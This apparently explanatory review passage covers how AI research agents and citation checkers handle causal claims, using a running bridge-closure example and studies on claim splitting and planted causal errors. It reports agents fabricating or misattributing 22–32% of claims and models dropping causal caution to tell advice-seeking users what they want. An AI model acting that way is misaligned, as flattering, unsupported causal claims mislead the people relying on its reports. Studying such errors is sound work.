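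For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) collected the final reports of six agents and the interim summaries that the agents displayed as they worked. They split these into single claims and checked the claims against the documents that the agent had retrieved. They called a claim fabricated if nothing in the retrieved material supported it, and misattributed if the cited document did not support it but another retrieved document did. Depending on the agent, between 22% and 32% of claims were fabricated or misattributed. Ordinary users would probably see lower rates, because the researchers selected 75 questions that had caused many errors in two other agents and added 25 that had no answer.

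Zhan and colleagues found that the agents relied heavily on documents they found early and made much less use of later ones, even when the later ones were more relevant. The agents also tended to pass over information that appeared in only a few places. When the researchers grouped similar passages into clusters, the agents ignored 84% of the small clusters and 74% of the large ones among the most relevant quarter. The evidence an agent uses affects which causes it is likely to mention. If ten articles about the bridge discussed the maintenance budget and one mentioned the lorry, such an agent would be more likely to leave out the lorry than the budget.

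However, the researchers counted a cluster as used if the agent used any passage in it. A cluster of ten passages has more chances to be counted than a cluster of two, so some of the difference may come from the counting rule.

Early mistakes can also affect later work. In the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of the process. An agent that decided early that budget cuts had closed the bridge might spend its remaining searches on the budget. Such cases seem uncommon, though. In the five agents whose plans were visible, fewer than 2% of planned steps relied on an earlier false claim.

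Research on medical questions comes closer to causal claims, because whether a treatment works is a question of cause and effect. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared AI-written conclusions with those of Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical trials. Between 94% and 100% of each system's conclusions contained at least one claim that the review did not support. For three research agents, between 55% and 75% contained at least one claim that contradicted the review. Because the paper compared conclusions with the Cochrane review rather than with the documents the agent had cited, a conclusion could fail even if its own sources supported it.

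### Caution about causes when users want advice

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether models remain careful about causation when someone wants a recommendation. The experiment used six scenarios about companies adopting AI, each with a correlation that does not justify a causal claim. In one, the time needed to write reports fell by 40% after a firm adopted AI, but the firm was also improving its workflow. In another, firms that adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, but they may have adopted the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings.

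Each scenario had two versions. The academic version asked the model to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships". The advisory version asked for management advice that the user could present at a meeting. Four models answered each version of each scenario ten times, for a total of 480 answers. A model judge scored them on this scale:

- 0: The answer treats the correlation as causal.
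- 1: It contains only a vague reservation, such as "please consider carefully".
- 2: It names a specific alternative explanation, such as another factor that could have produced the same result.
- 3: It explains what would be needed to establish a cause, such as a control group.

Okumura counted a score of 2 or 3 as maintaining caution. In a second experiment, the models answered the advisory prompts again and then received a one-line request to reconsider their judgement from the perspective of causal relationships. The last column below gives the share of incautious answers that became cautious after this request.

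| Model | Cautious, academic | Cautious, advisory | Recovered after request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 71.4% |

Of the 35 cautious answers to advisory prompts, 34 came from one scenario, in which the user asked how the company should judge the evidence. In the other five scenarios, the user wanted a recommendation or help presenting one, and only one of the 200 answers was cautious.

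Okumura's explanation is that helpfulness makes the models less cautious. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer those that match their expectations. A manager who wants a proposal may not welcome a discussion of control groups, so a model may learn to leave it out. The high recovery rates suggest that the models can recognise the problem but usually don't mention it.

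But the experiment doesn't isolate helpfulness as the reason. The academic prompt and the request to reconsider both mention causal relationships, while the advisory prompt does not, so the models may just discuss causation when a prompt mentions it. Testing an academic prompt that doesn't mention causation, or an advisory prompt that does, would help separate the two explanations. Okumura similarly proposes putting the advisory question and the request to reconsider into one prompt.

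The study is a working paper by one researcher, all six scenarios are about adopting AI, and all the prompts were in Japanese. The model judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the models tested. Okumura scored 50 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 90% of them, but all 50 were Claude Opus 4.7's own answers to advisory prompts.

An AI system probably won't warn a user about causation if the user asks for advice without mentioning it. Asking the model to reconsider its answer is an easy remedy, but it can make longer reports worse. According to *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), OpenAI's research agent lost an average of seven supported claims when it revised a report, and Perplexity's agent removed every citation from 68% of the reports it revised after reflecting on its own draft.

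### Seeing a cause where the data show none

In Okumura's scenarios there was at least a correlation for the models to misread. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, removed even that. They adapted a standard psychology experiment in which people read a series of patient records and judge whether a medicine works. Suppose 100 patients take a pill and 40 recover, while another 100 take nothing and 40 of them recover too. Psychologists measure the relationship, or contingency, as the difference between the two recovery rates:

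P(recovery | pill) − P(recovery | no pill) = 0.4 − 0.4 = 0

The patients did equally well without the pill, so the records give no reason to think that it works.

Carro and colleagues wrote 1,000 medical scenarios, each with 20 to 100 patient records and a contingency of zero, meaning that the outcome was equally likely with or without the treatment. Three models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 ("not effective") to 100 ("totally effective"), and the right answer was always 0. GPT-4o-Mini's median rating was about 76, and it never answered 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a median of 50 and answered 0 in 4.6% of cases, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had a median of 45 and answered 0 in 20.5%.

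The ratings were no lower for invented medicines and diseases, about which the models could have known nothing, than for real treatments such as paracetamol for fever. This suggests that the ratings don't simply reflect prior medical knowledge, which a model might reasonably trust over a few dozen records.

The rating scale is a better reason for doubt. The right answer was 0, the lowest possible rating, so every error had to be in the direction of seeing a cause, and models may avoid the ends of a scale. Carro and colleagues also describe the scale as running from 1 to 100, which would have made models even less likely to answer 0 if the prompt had the same wording. The study had no human participants for comparison, and people make this mistake too. All three models date from 2024. The study shows that those models did not reliably compare the two recovery rates, but the size of their ratings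 means little.

### Connections that no source makes

The most direct evidence that models invent connections between documents comes from STORM, an early research system described in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). STORM collected about 100 web sources on a topic and used GPT-4 to write an article from them. A small model checked the citations and classed about 15% of the sentences as unsupported. One of the researchers then read all the unsupported sentences in ten articles and sorted the errors. The most common error, and a bigger problem than invented facts, was "improper inferential linking", in which GPT-4 connected information that the sources had not connected.

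Ten experienced Wikipedia editors also reviewed STORM's articles, and several of their complaints were about the system connecting unrelated facts. One editor objected that the article on Typhoon Hinnamnor linked the typhoon to climate change, and wrote that an article should not make such links "unless explicitly connected by the source". The bridge answer has the same fault, because it connects the union's letter to the inspection report.

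Some improper links aren't causal, however. Shao and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the importance of religion in the town of Lahaina. It cites a source that discusses religion in Hawaii but never mentions Lahaina. Shao and colleagues don't report how many of the links were about causes.

Nobody has measured how often causal explanations built from many documents are unsupported. It is reasonable to guess that they often are, because research agents make many unsupported statements, the most common fault in STORM's unsupported sentences was an invented connection, and models often claim causes that their data cannot establish. But the finding about connections rests on one person's reading of ten articles by a 2024 system. The studies by Okumura and by Carro and colleagues gave models one set of data at a time, so neither tested what a model does with several documents, such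 as an inspection report, a newspaper article and a letter from a union.

Causal links may be unsupported less often than statements in general, because news reports often state a cause outright and a model only has to repeat it. They could also be unsupported more often, since a model that connects events from different documents may have no source for the connection. To find out, researchers would have to sample AI-written reports, pick out the causal claims and grade every link against the sources.

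## How do citation checks work, and where does the causal link drop out?

Grading every causal link by hand takes too long for a large evaluation, so researchers mostly use checkers, which are programs or models that test whether a text supports a claim. Most checkers follow the same procedure, which suits names, dates and events but can drop a "because" at the first step, before the checker compares anything with a source.

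### The standard procedure

FActScore, a 2023 method for checking long answers, and SAFE, its 2024 successor, set the pattern that many later checkers follow:

1. **Split the answer.** A language model breaks each sentence into atomic facts, which are short statements containing one piece of information each.
2. **Make each fact self-contained.** The model replaces words such as "it" with what they refer to, because the checker will see each fact on its own. FActScore lacks this step, and SAFE added it.
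3. **Find the text to check against.** A citation check uses the documents that the answer cites. FActScore uses Wikipedia and SAFE uses Google Search, because they test whether a fact is true and not whether a citation supports it.
4. **Test entailment.** A model reads the text and the fact and decides whether one supports the other. It may be a general language model or a smaller one trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither.
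5. **Average.** The score is the share of facts that passed.

For the bridge answer, the first step might produce "The council cut its maintenance budget", "Corrosion spread", "A girder cracked" and "The bridge closed". All four pass, and the answer scores 100%. None of the four facts includes the causal link that "so" expressed in the answer, and later steps can't test a claim that the first step left out.

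The procedure relies on a rule that *Atomic-SNLI* (2026) spells out: a text entails a sentence if and only if it entails every atomic fact in the sentence. That holds only when the facts together mean as much as the sentence did. Let A be the budget cut and B the corrosion. The sentence "A, so B" makes three claims:

A ∧ B ∧ (A caused B)

Given the sentence "A caused B", a checker that keeps only the events tests whether A and B both happened. The documents entail this weaker statement, but not that A caused B.

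How much of the causal story survives depends on the split. Here are three reasonable ways to split the same answer:

| Split | Claims to check | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Events only | Budget cut; corrosion spread; girder cracked; bridge closed | 4 of 4 |
| Simple sentences | Budget cut; corrosion spread; corrosion cracked a girder; bridge closed | 3 of 4 |
| Events and links | The four events; cut led to corrosion; corrosion led to crack; crack led to closure | 5 of 7 |

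The "simple sentences" split keeps the link from corrosion to the crack because the answer expresses it with a verb. "Corrosion cracked a girder" looks like an ordinary fact, so a model asked for short statements may well keep it. The link from the budget cut to the corrosion is the worst supported in the answer, and it is the easiest to lose because it depends on the word "so", which joins two clauses without being part of either.

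Even when the answer is split into claims in a way that keeps every causal link, it scores 71%, because the average gives a link the same weight as any other claim. If the same sentence appeared in a report with 100 other claims, all supported, the report would score 98%.

### Citation precision and claim coverage

Citation checks usually report two scores, one for the citations and one for the sentences. Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScholar-Bench*, defined both for a benchmark in which an AI system receives the abstract of a scientific paper and writes the paper's "related work" section, with citations. A citation counts as precise if its source supports at least one claim in the sentence it is attached to:

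citation precision = precise citations / all citations

Claim coverage is stricter about content. For a report of n sentences,

claim coverage = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

where cᵢ is 1 if the sources support every claim in sentence i, and 0 otherwise. The relevant sources are those cited in the sentence itself or within w sentences on either side. Patel and colleagues set w to 1 for their main results, so a sentence can draw on the citations of both its neighbours. They also treat the user's query as a source that every sentence cites.

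The bridge answer has three citations. D4 supports the budget cut, D1 the corrosion, and D3 the crack and the closure, so citation precision is 3/3. The answer's two unsupported causal links don't lower this score, because each citation needs to support only one claim. *CiteEval* (2025) objects to giving full marks in such cases. Its example is a sentence that contrasts two kinds of network device but cites a source covering only one of them. Readers cannot verify the whole sentence from that source, however good it is, and the citation may lead them to trust the half it doesn't support.

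Claim coverage for the bridge answer must be 0 or 1, because the answer is a single sentence. The sentence fails if the judge treats "so corrosion spread" as a claim about a cause, but passes if the judge looks only for the events. Patel and colleagues ask their model judge whether the references support "all aspects of the claim". Their instructions don't mention causes, so the judge has to decide whether the causal link expressed by "so" counts as an aspect.

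A strict coverage rule that does count links would catch the error, but the score would also depend on how the text is split into sentences. Suppose the system had written: "The council cut its maintenance budget [D4]. As a result, corrosion spread [D1]. The corrosion cracked a girder, so the council closed the bridge [D3]." The first sentence passes and the other two fail, so the same story scores one third instead of zero. If the system dropped "As a result" and wrote "A girder cracked" in the last sentence, coverage would be 100%, although most readers would still think the budget cut caused the closure. In *Seeing Through the MiRAGE*, Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025) make the related complaint that grading whole sentences penalises a sentence with several claims for one unsupported part, and so rewards unnatural text made of short sentences.

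Counting the query as a source makes sense when the query is a paper's abstract, but it would be a bad rule for questions about causes. If someone asked how budget cuts had closed the bridge, the check would count the question as support for that causal link, even though the documents don't state it.

These are some of Patel and colleagues' results on 63 papers:

| System | Citation precision | Claim coverage |
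|---|---|---|
| STORM, with Llama 4 | 23.8% | 58.6% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 39.9% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 with a search tool | 70.1% | 76.0% |
| Patel and colleagues' own system, with GPT-4.1 and Claude | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| Human authors (estimated by hand from a small sample) | 90.0% | 85.0% |

STORM's coverage is more than twice its precision, even though coverage requires support for every claim. This can happen because irrelevant citations lower only precision, while good citations in neighbouring sentences raise only coverage. Patel and colleagues found that coverage rose for every system as they widened the window from zero to five sentences. They advise against very wide windows, because readers then struggle to connect a claim with its source.

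Neither score shows what kind of claim failed. OpenAI's agent wrote something unsupported in 86% of its sentences, but the fault in each could be a wrong detail, an invented cause or a misplaced citation.

### How often splitting loses a relation

In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured what the first two steps leave out. They collected answers from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B to 14 real user prompts, then used SAFE's splitter to break the answers into 451 facts. Four annotators then looked for two faults.

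An extracted fact is incomplete if it needs more context to keep the meaning it had in the answer. For example, one answer included the claim that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, and SAFE extracted the fall in price but left out the condition. The annotators judged 12.68% of the facts incomplete, and about half of these had lost a condition.

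A missing fact is a relation between parts of the answer that no extracted fact contains. The annotators counted only relations of time and of "contingency", a linguistic category that covers conditions as well as causes and reasons. They found an average of 1.24 missing facts per answer, compared with 24.5 extracted facts. One missing fact was a causal relation that the gold answer expressed with the word "making".

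So SAFE typically lost about one such relation per answer. The sample is small. At 24.5 facts per answer, the 451 facts come from only about 18 answers, from which SAFE lost perhaps 23 relations in total. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of these were causal. The prompts were also general, and an answer to a "why" question probably contains more causal links to lose.

### VeriFact's repair

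VeriFact, the method that Liu and colleagues built in response, adds a repair stage after splitting. For missing relations it works like this:

1. A program compares each extracted fact with the original answer, finds the longest run of text they share, and marks that run as covered. Whatever remains unmarked at the end is a dropped span.
2. Three language models each decide whether a dropped span signals a relation of time or contingency.
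3. The models check that no existing fact already expresses the relation.
4. If any of the three models reports a missing relation, a model writes it out as a new fact.

In the bridge answer, the dropped spans would include "so". A model should identify it as a causal word and write a sentence like "Corrosion spread because the council cut its maintenance budget", which the checker can then reject.

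The repair step rewrites a fact if any one model reports a missing relation. Individually, the models agreed poorly with the annotators (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but together they found 85% of the missing relations that people had marked. False alarms do little harm because rewriting a fact that was already fine usually leaves it correct.

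Liu and colleagues then compared five methods on answers they had selected for having many such faults:

| Method | Incomplete facts | Missing relations per answer | Human-written facts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.4% | 0.86 | 60.0% |
| SAFE | 56.7% | 1.22 | 77.5% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 41.7% | 1.46 | 72.5% |
| VERIFY | 43.4% | 0.51 | 78.7% |
| VeriFact | 22.5% | 0.76 | 87.1% |

VeriFact left out 37% fewer relations than SAFE, but that is still well over half as many. GPT-4o counted the missing relations using the same prompt that VeriFact uses to find them, and it is also one of VeriFact's three models. This could make VeriFact's result look better than it is, but a version without GPT-4o also left 0.76 missing relations per answer. VERIFY left out the fewest relations, although it has no step for finding them. It splits answers into fewer, longer facts, so fewer connecting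 words fall between one fact and the next.

When annotators repaired incomplete facts by hand, 24.9% of the repaired facts received a different label, and the evidence contradicted considerably more of them than before. Liu and colleagues conclude that incomplete facts make models look more accurate than they are. They did not run the same test on missing relations, so the number of recovered relations that were false is unknown.

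The repair depends on a dropped word, so it would find nothing in an answer that puts the budget cut just before the corrosion and leaves readers to infer the cause. Another limit is that VeriFact checks facts against Google Search results. It might accept the claim that budget cuts cause corrosion because of a web page about neglected bridges, even if D1 to D5 don't support it. An evaluator could keep the repair but check the new facts against the cited documents instead.

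### Keeping the link attached to the fact

Other researchers try to keep the causal link intact. *ElementCheck* (2026) keeps each sentence whole and marks the elements that depend on one another, including causes and effects, as points to verify. Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2025), in *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking*, extract the relations between events from both the claim and the evidence, then apply rules to find conflicts between the two chains of events. They note that fact-checkers often reject claims because they give the wrong cause, but that automated methods have no dedicated way to reason about causes.

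*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) attaches context to a fact as labelled qualifiers, such as its time, place or cause, and scores each qualifier separately. The claim that corrosion spread because of the budget cut would count as two units, so the checker could mark the spread as supported and the cause as unsupported.

TriQua's scores correlated at about 0.9 with human scores on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. But biographies probably contain few disputed causes, and the human scores measured only the share of atomic facts that were supported. Catching an invented cause would therefore not improve a method's correlation with the human scores unless the annotators' list of facts included the causal link.

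### Is splitting worth the trouble?

Checking whole sentences would keep the causal links that splitting can lose. The main argument against it is that long claims are harder to verify. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found in an error analysis that the model tended to pass an unsplit statement with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. A judge might likewise pass the whole bridge answer after finding only the budget cut, the corrosion and the closure in the documents. Splitting also shows which part of a sentence is wrong.

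It is less clear whether splitting makes the final verdict more accurate. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, found that the best claim size depends on the checker. One 7-billion-parameter model was most confident when each claim contained two facts rather than one. When they trained a small model to choose how finely to split claims for a given checker, accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points over existing methods. But they built their longer claims by merging separate facts and counted a claim as true if every part was true, so their result concerns how much a checker can handle at once and doesn't test whether it detects a false "because".

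Splitting also creates more chances for error when every part has to pass. If a checker wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it will pass a fully supported answer with seven claims only about 81% of the time (0.97⁷). This may partly explain why the four small models in *Atomic-SNLI* were 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points less accurate on atomic facts than on whole sentences.

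*CREDENCE* (2026), a method for splitting claims before fact-checking, describes its rule for combining verdicts in two incompatible ways: a majority vote, and a rule under which one refuted or uncertain part decides the verdict. With five of its seven claims supported, the bridge answer would pass the more forgiving majority vote despite its two unsupported claims, but fail the stricter rule.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer an explanation for why earlier studies disagreed about whether splitting claims helps. They split 399 complicated claims from Twitter rumours about five news events into 1,169 smaller claims. For each small claim, annotators marked the sentences in news articles that settled it. A model then judged the original claims under three arrangements: unsplit, split with the full evidence repeated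 after each small claim, and split with each small claim next to its own marked sentences. Splitting helped only in the last arrangement. Repeating the full evidence did not improve the verdicts and often made them worse, and the same happened on two other datasets.

The favourable arrangement is hard to reproduce for causal links. In Akhter and colleagues' main experiment, the model also received human verdicts on the small claims, which a working checker wouldn't have. An event usually has its own sentence in the sources, as the budget cut does in the union's letter, but no source sentence states a link that the answer's writer invented. A checker that searches for the nearest match will return sentences about the two events instead.

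Whole-sentence checks may also handle causes poorly. On Zheng and colleagues' reordered stories, a model did no better than guessing when it judged one fact at a time, and only somewhat better when it read the whole text. The most sensible compromise seems to be splitting sentences into short claims and keeping each causal link as a separate claim, so that the checker can still test it.

### One source at a time, or all together?

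Even when the causal link is kept as a claim, a checker that tests each document separately can wrongly reject it, because the support may be split between two documents. In the earlier variation on the bridge case, the engineer's final report and a police log together entail that the lorry caused the crack, but neither supports that link alone.

According to Martin and colleagues, ARGUE tests a sentence against each of its citations separately, while ALCE, an influential 2023 benchmark, joins the cited passages into one text and tests the sentence against that. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) also join the passages in *VeriCite*, though they note that models trained for natural language inference struggle when one statement needs several citations. RAGAS, another common method, is meant to compare claims with all the retrieved documents, but Martin and colleagues ran it one document at a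 time because the documents were too long to process together.

It isn't entirely clear whether DeepScholar-Bench checks a claim against its references together or one at a time. The judge receives a claim and a set of references, which suggests that it reads them together, but Patel and colleagues also describe a sentence as covered if any one citation in the window supports it.

A study of logic problems suggests that checking a step against only its cited premises can reject many sound conclusions. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) examined proofs in which people had listed the premises behind each step. They translated the steps into formal logic and used a solver, a program that tests entailment mechanically. The listed premises failed to entail 230 steps, but 191 of those passed when the solver could use all the premises in the problem. Most of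 the failures therefore came from incomplete citations. Of the remaining 39, 21 were human reasoning errors.

The bridge answer is a mild example of this. It never cites D5, so a check of only its cited documents would find nothing that connects corrosion with the crack. A check of all five documents would find D5 and grade the link as suggested rather than absent.

A solver can safely read every premise at once because, unlike a language model, it cannot add its own. *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems with several valid solutions, gives an example where a model drew a conclusion from two facts but left out the rule that connects them. The formal checker rejected the step, but the model judges passed it, apparently because they filled in the missing rule themselves. *LogicGraph* describes this as a systematic bias in which judges favor plausibility over logical validity.

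The equivalent rule in the bridge case is that neglected steel rusts. Suppose the answer has the three-sentence form, and a judge is checking "As a result, corrosion spread [D1]". If the judge is given only the inspection report, which doesn't mention the budget cut, it will probably reject the link. With a window of one sentence, it is given both the union's letter and the inspection report. Neither document mentions the other's subject, but the judge can connect them using background knowledge about steel, as the system that wrote the answer did.

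*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) partly addresses this problem by recording individual and joint support separately. Under its scoring rule, several model judges identify the individual documents that support a claim and vote separately on whether two documents support it jointly. Joint support requires more than half of the weighted vote and, if more than one judge gives a valid answer, at least two judges in favour. The claim earns credit only if the answer cites the support that the judges accepted.

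An evaluator using such a rule could accept the link from the lorry to the crack and would know that it depends on a combination of documents, which a person should check first. The judges' vote would be less likely to catch the unsupported link from the budget cut to the corrosion, since every judge is likely to fill in the missing step the same way.

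## How many false causal links do automatic checkers catch?

Measuring how often checkers miss a false causal link requires answers already known to contain one, and few datasets label such errors separately. The most direct test is *Face4RAG* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese-language benchmark on which four common checkers rejected between 43% and 61% of the answers containing a false causal link. The same checkers rejected at least 99% of answers that contradicted the source. They used models that are now old, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest, but the experiment also shows which steps of a check miss the errors.

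### Planting errors in sound answers

Xu and colleagues based their error types on the reading section of China's university entrance exam, in which candidates decide whether statements agree with a passage. One passage says that contact between Chinese and foreign cultures turned Ming dynasty porcelain from single-coloured to multicoloured. It treats blue-and-white porcelain as an illustration of a society becoming more diverse. One false statement is that the change in porcelain drove society towards diversity.

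This is an example of "causal confusion", which means either reversing a cause and its effect or adding a causal link that the source does not make. The porcelain statement adds a link, as does the bridge answer when it links the budget cut to the corrosion.

For the benchmark, GPT-4 added errors to sound answers from an existing set of Chinese web questions, using a different prompt for each type of error. It also paraphrased some sound answers. Twelve people then compared the answers with their reference texts, which left 394 sound answers and 905 faulty ones.

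The four checkers divide an answer differently. FActScore tests atomic facts one at a time, while RAGAS extracts statements and judges them together. RefChecker turns the answer into triplets, each made up of two things and the relation between them, such as "corrosion, cracked, girder". FELM divides the text into short spans and judges them together.

| Checker | Contradictions caught | False causal links caught | Sound answers rejected | Causal links noticed (estimate) |
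|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4 | 100% | 60.7% | 66.5% | 0% |
| RAGAS, with GPT-4 | 99.3% | 50.0% | 26.4% | 32% |
| RefChecker | 100% | 50.0% | 23.9% | 34% |
| FELM | 99.3% | 42.9% | 22.3% | 26% |

FActScore had the highest detection rate for causal errors, but it accepted only 33.5% of the sound answers. It was slightly more likely to reject a sound answer than one with a false causal link, so its rejections are not evidence that a causal link is false. If a single rejected fact was enough to fail an answer, occasional mistakes about individual facts could explain why it rejected so many sound answers.

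The last column of the table is a rough correction for false alarms. Suppose a checker notices a share d of the false links, and rejects the other answers as often as it rejects sound ones, at a rate f. The share of answers with a false link that it rejects is then

r = d + (1 − d)f

and therefore

d = (r − f) / (1 − f)

For RAGAS this gives (0.5 − 0.264) / (1 − 0.264), or about 32%. For FActScore the result is below zero, which the table shows as 0%. The correction assumes that false alarms are equally common in sound and faulty answers. That may not be exactly true, because paraphrasing could have made some sound answers harder to match to their sources. Still, the correction suggests that RAGAS and RefChecker detected about a third of the false links rather than half.

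Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 did not clearly help the checkers catch causal errors. FActScore caught 64.3% of them with GPT-3.5 and 60.7% with GPT-4, while RAGAS caught 39.3% and 50.0%. Today's models are much stronger than either and would probably do better on the links they are asked to judge, but not on links that are lost when the checker splits an explanation into separate claims.

### What 28 answers can show

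Xu and colleagues report percentages without saying how many answers had each type of error. The percentages for causal confusion all correspond to whole numbers of answers if that group has 28 answers, or a multiple of 28. For example, 60.71% is 17 out of 28 and 42.86% is 12 out of 28. The smallest group sizes that fit the percentages for all the error types add up to 905, the total number of faulty answers, so the causal group must have 28.

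A score of 14 out of 28 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 33% to 67% (a 95% confidence interval). FELM and FActScore differ by only five answers, and RAGAS's score changes by three between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These differences are not good evidence about which checker is better at finding false causes. Estimating a rate near 50% to within five percentage points would take nearly 400 cases.

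The 28 answers also mix reversed links with added ones, with no separate scores for the two. Reversed links may well be easier to catch. If a source says that information technology led to the spread of big data, an answer that reverses the link contradicts that sentence. An added link contradicts nothing in the source, so the checker has to notice that support is missing.

### Keeping the link and then testing it

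Xu and colleagues also built their own checker, L-Face4RAG, which differs from the usual procedure in two ways.

The first change is that GPT-4 separates sentences only when they have no strong connection in meaning or logic. It replaces pronouns but otherwise keeps the wording as close to the original as possible. The bridge answer would probably stay in one piece. So would the first two sentences of the longer version, because "As a result" connects them.

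The second change is an extra stage. GPT-4 first checks the facts in each piece against the source, and then makes a separate comparison of the logic:

1. It finds the part of the source that is relevant to the piece.
2. It identifies the connecting words in both texts and what they join.
3. It decides what kind of relation each one expresses, such as cause or condition, and which part is the cause and which the effect.
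4. It compares the two structures and rejects the piece if they don't match.

An answer passes only if every piece passes both stages. In the bridge case, the first stage would find the budget cut and the corrosion in the documents. The second would identify the answer's claim that the cut caused the corrosion, look for the same causal link in D1 and D4, and find none.

L-Face4RAG caught 26 of the 28 causal errors and rejected only 3.8% of the sound answers. The researchers then removed one change at a time:

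| Version | False causal links caught | Sound answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Full L-Face4RAG | 26 of 28 (92.9%) | 3.8% |
| With ordinary splitting | 9 of 28 (32.1%) | 8.4% |
| Without the logic stage | 10 of 28 (35.7%) | 2.5% |

The two changes depend on each other. A logic stage has little to examine if the splitter has removed the connecting words. Even when the words are kept, a model told to check facts may check the two events and ignore the "so" between them. The gap between 26 and 10 is much too large to be explained by chance, even with 28 cases, but the true rate for the full version could be as low as about 77%.

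Ordinary splitting also made some non-causal errors harder to detect. When an answer swapped two details, such as how long a silkworm spends in each stage of its life, detection fell from 98.8% to 74.1%. Keeping related text together seems to help whenever an error is in how details relate to each other.

There are reasons to expect lower scores elsewhere. GPT-4 both planted the errors and checked for them, and the researchers designed the logic stage for those kinds of error. Their benchmark also gives the checker a set reference text for each question, whereas in the bridge case the two events are in different documents, and a judge may supply the missing relation from background knowledge that neglected steel rusts. L-Face4RAG had the best or joint-best score on six of seven English benchmarks, averaging 84.2% against 78.4% for RefChecker, but those results do not separate out causal errors.

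*Diagnosing and Repairing Factual Errors in RAG under Budget Constraints* (2026) uses a similar remedy. It notes that entailment checks can miss an answer that mentions the right things but gets the relation between them wrong, so its method extracts the relations from the answer and compares them with the source in a separate step.

### Why overall accuracy hides the problem

Planted errors can test whether a checker catches false causal links, but not how often models produce them. Xu and colleagues had six models answer 200 questions each and asked people to classify the errors. About 37% of the 1,200 answers were faulty, and 6.96% of the faulty ones contained some kind of logical error. The breakdown by model implies only about seven cases of causal confusion, or about one in every 170 answers.

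This figure is probably too low. The annotators judged each answer segment by segment, so they could have missed links between segments, just as a checker can. An invented cause would also fit their category for information that cannot be traced to the reference, which covered nearly three quarters of the faulty answers. And nothing suggests that the 200 questions were mainly about why something happened.

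Whatever the true rate of causal errors, the seven counted in these real answers barely affect a checker's overall accuracy. A checker that missed all seven would lose only 0.6 percentage points. Removing the logic stage from L-Face4RAG lowered its overall accuracy on these answers from 87.75% to 86.50%, although the same stage had raised the number of answers with planted causal errors that it caught from 10 to 26. A team comparing overall scores might reasonably leave the stage out and then use the checker on "why" questions, where the stage matters most.

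### Other tests that include causal errors

Before Face4RAG, *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* included false causal links in a broader category called "discourse link error". It measured how closely the scores of several automatic checkers followed human judgements of 2,250 summaries, then repeated the calculation with one group of errors left out. If a checker had been good at catching that group, its agreement with people should fall.

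Two checkers generate questions from a summary and answer them from the article. Their agreement improved when the researchers left out discourse errors. The researchers suggest this is because such checkers learn to generate questions about people, places and things. A question like "What did the council cut?" has the same answer whether or not the cut caused any corrosion. The best checker for discourse errors tested entailment on the grammatical links between words.

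However, the discourse group also includes pronouns that refer to the wrong thing, so these results are only partly about causes. The researchers also report no discourse errors in their 1,000 one-sentence summaries, reasoning that such errors need several sentences. But the bridge answer has two unsupported causal links in one sentence.

A checker can learn to find false causes from examples in its training data, but such examples have been a small part of that data. *AMRFACT* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) turned correct summaries into graphs of their meaning, altered the graphs, and turned them back into text to produce false summaries for training. One alteration reversed cause and effect. Discourse link errors, which include these reversals, made up 3.7% of the errors in the final data, probably fewer than 300 examples, and some of those concerned the order of events rather than cause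 and effect.

*SynClaimEval* (Elaraby and Maheswari, 2025) tested the same kind of error on long documents. GPT-4o wrote true claims about reports, meetings, stories and medical articles, and then corrupted them. To produce a "discourse" error, it swapped a cause with its effect or misrepresented what supported what. GPT-4o then judged the claims against the documents. Depending on the source and length of the documents, it gave the intended verdict for 72% to 86% of the discourse errors, compared with 96% to 100% of the claims it had corrupted by adding or removing a "not".

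Few of the misses are likely to be corrupted claims that were still true, since human annotators agreed with the label for 99% of a sample of contradictory claims. The model did better here than the checkers did on Face4RAG, perhaps because it was newer and was given each claim whole, so no splitting step could remove the relation. But a swapped cause contradicts its source, so the result is only weak evidence about links that a writer has added. Claims with altered names or relations were also difficult, at 76% to 96%, so causes were not uniquely hard to check.

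### Errors that the answer keys miss

A benchmark can measure detection only for errors that its annotators have marked. RAGTruth, a widely used collection of AI-written answers and summaries, has many unmarked errors. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's verdicts with the original annotations. The verdicts differed from the annotations in 1,546 of the 2,675 cases, and two of the researchers then reviewed those cases.

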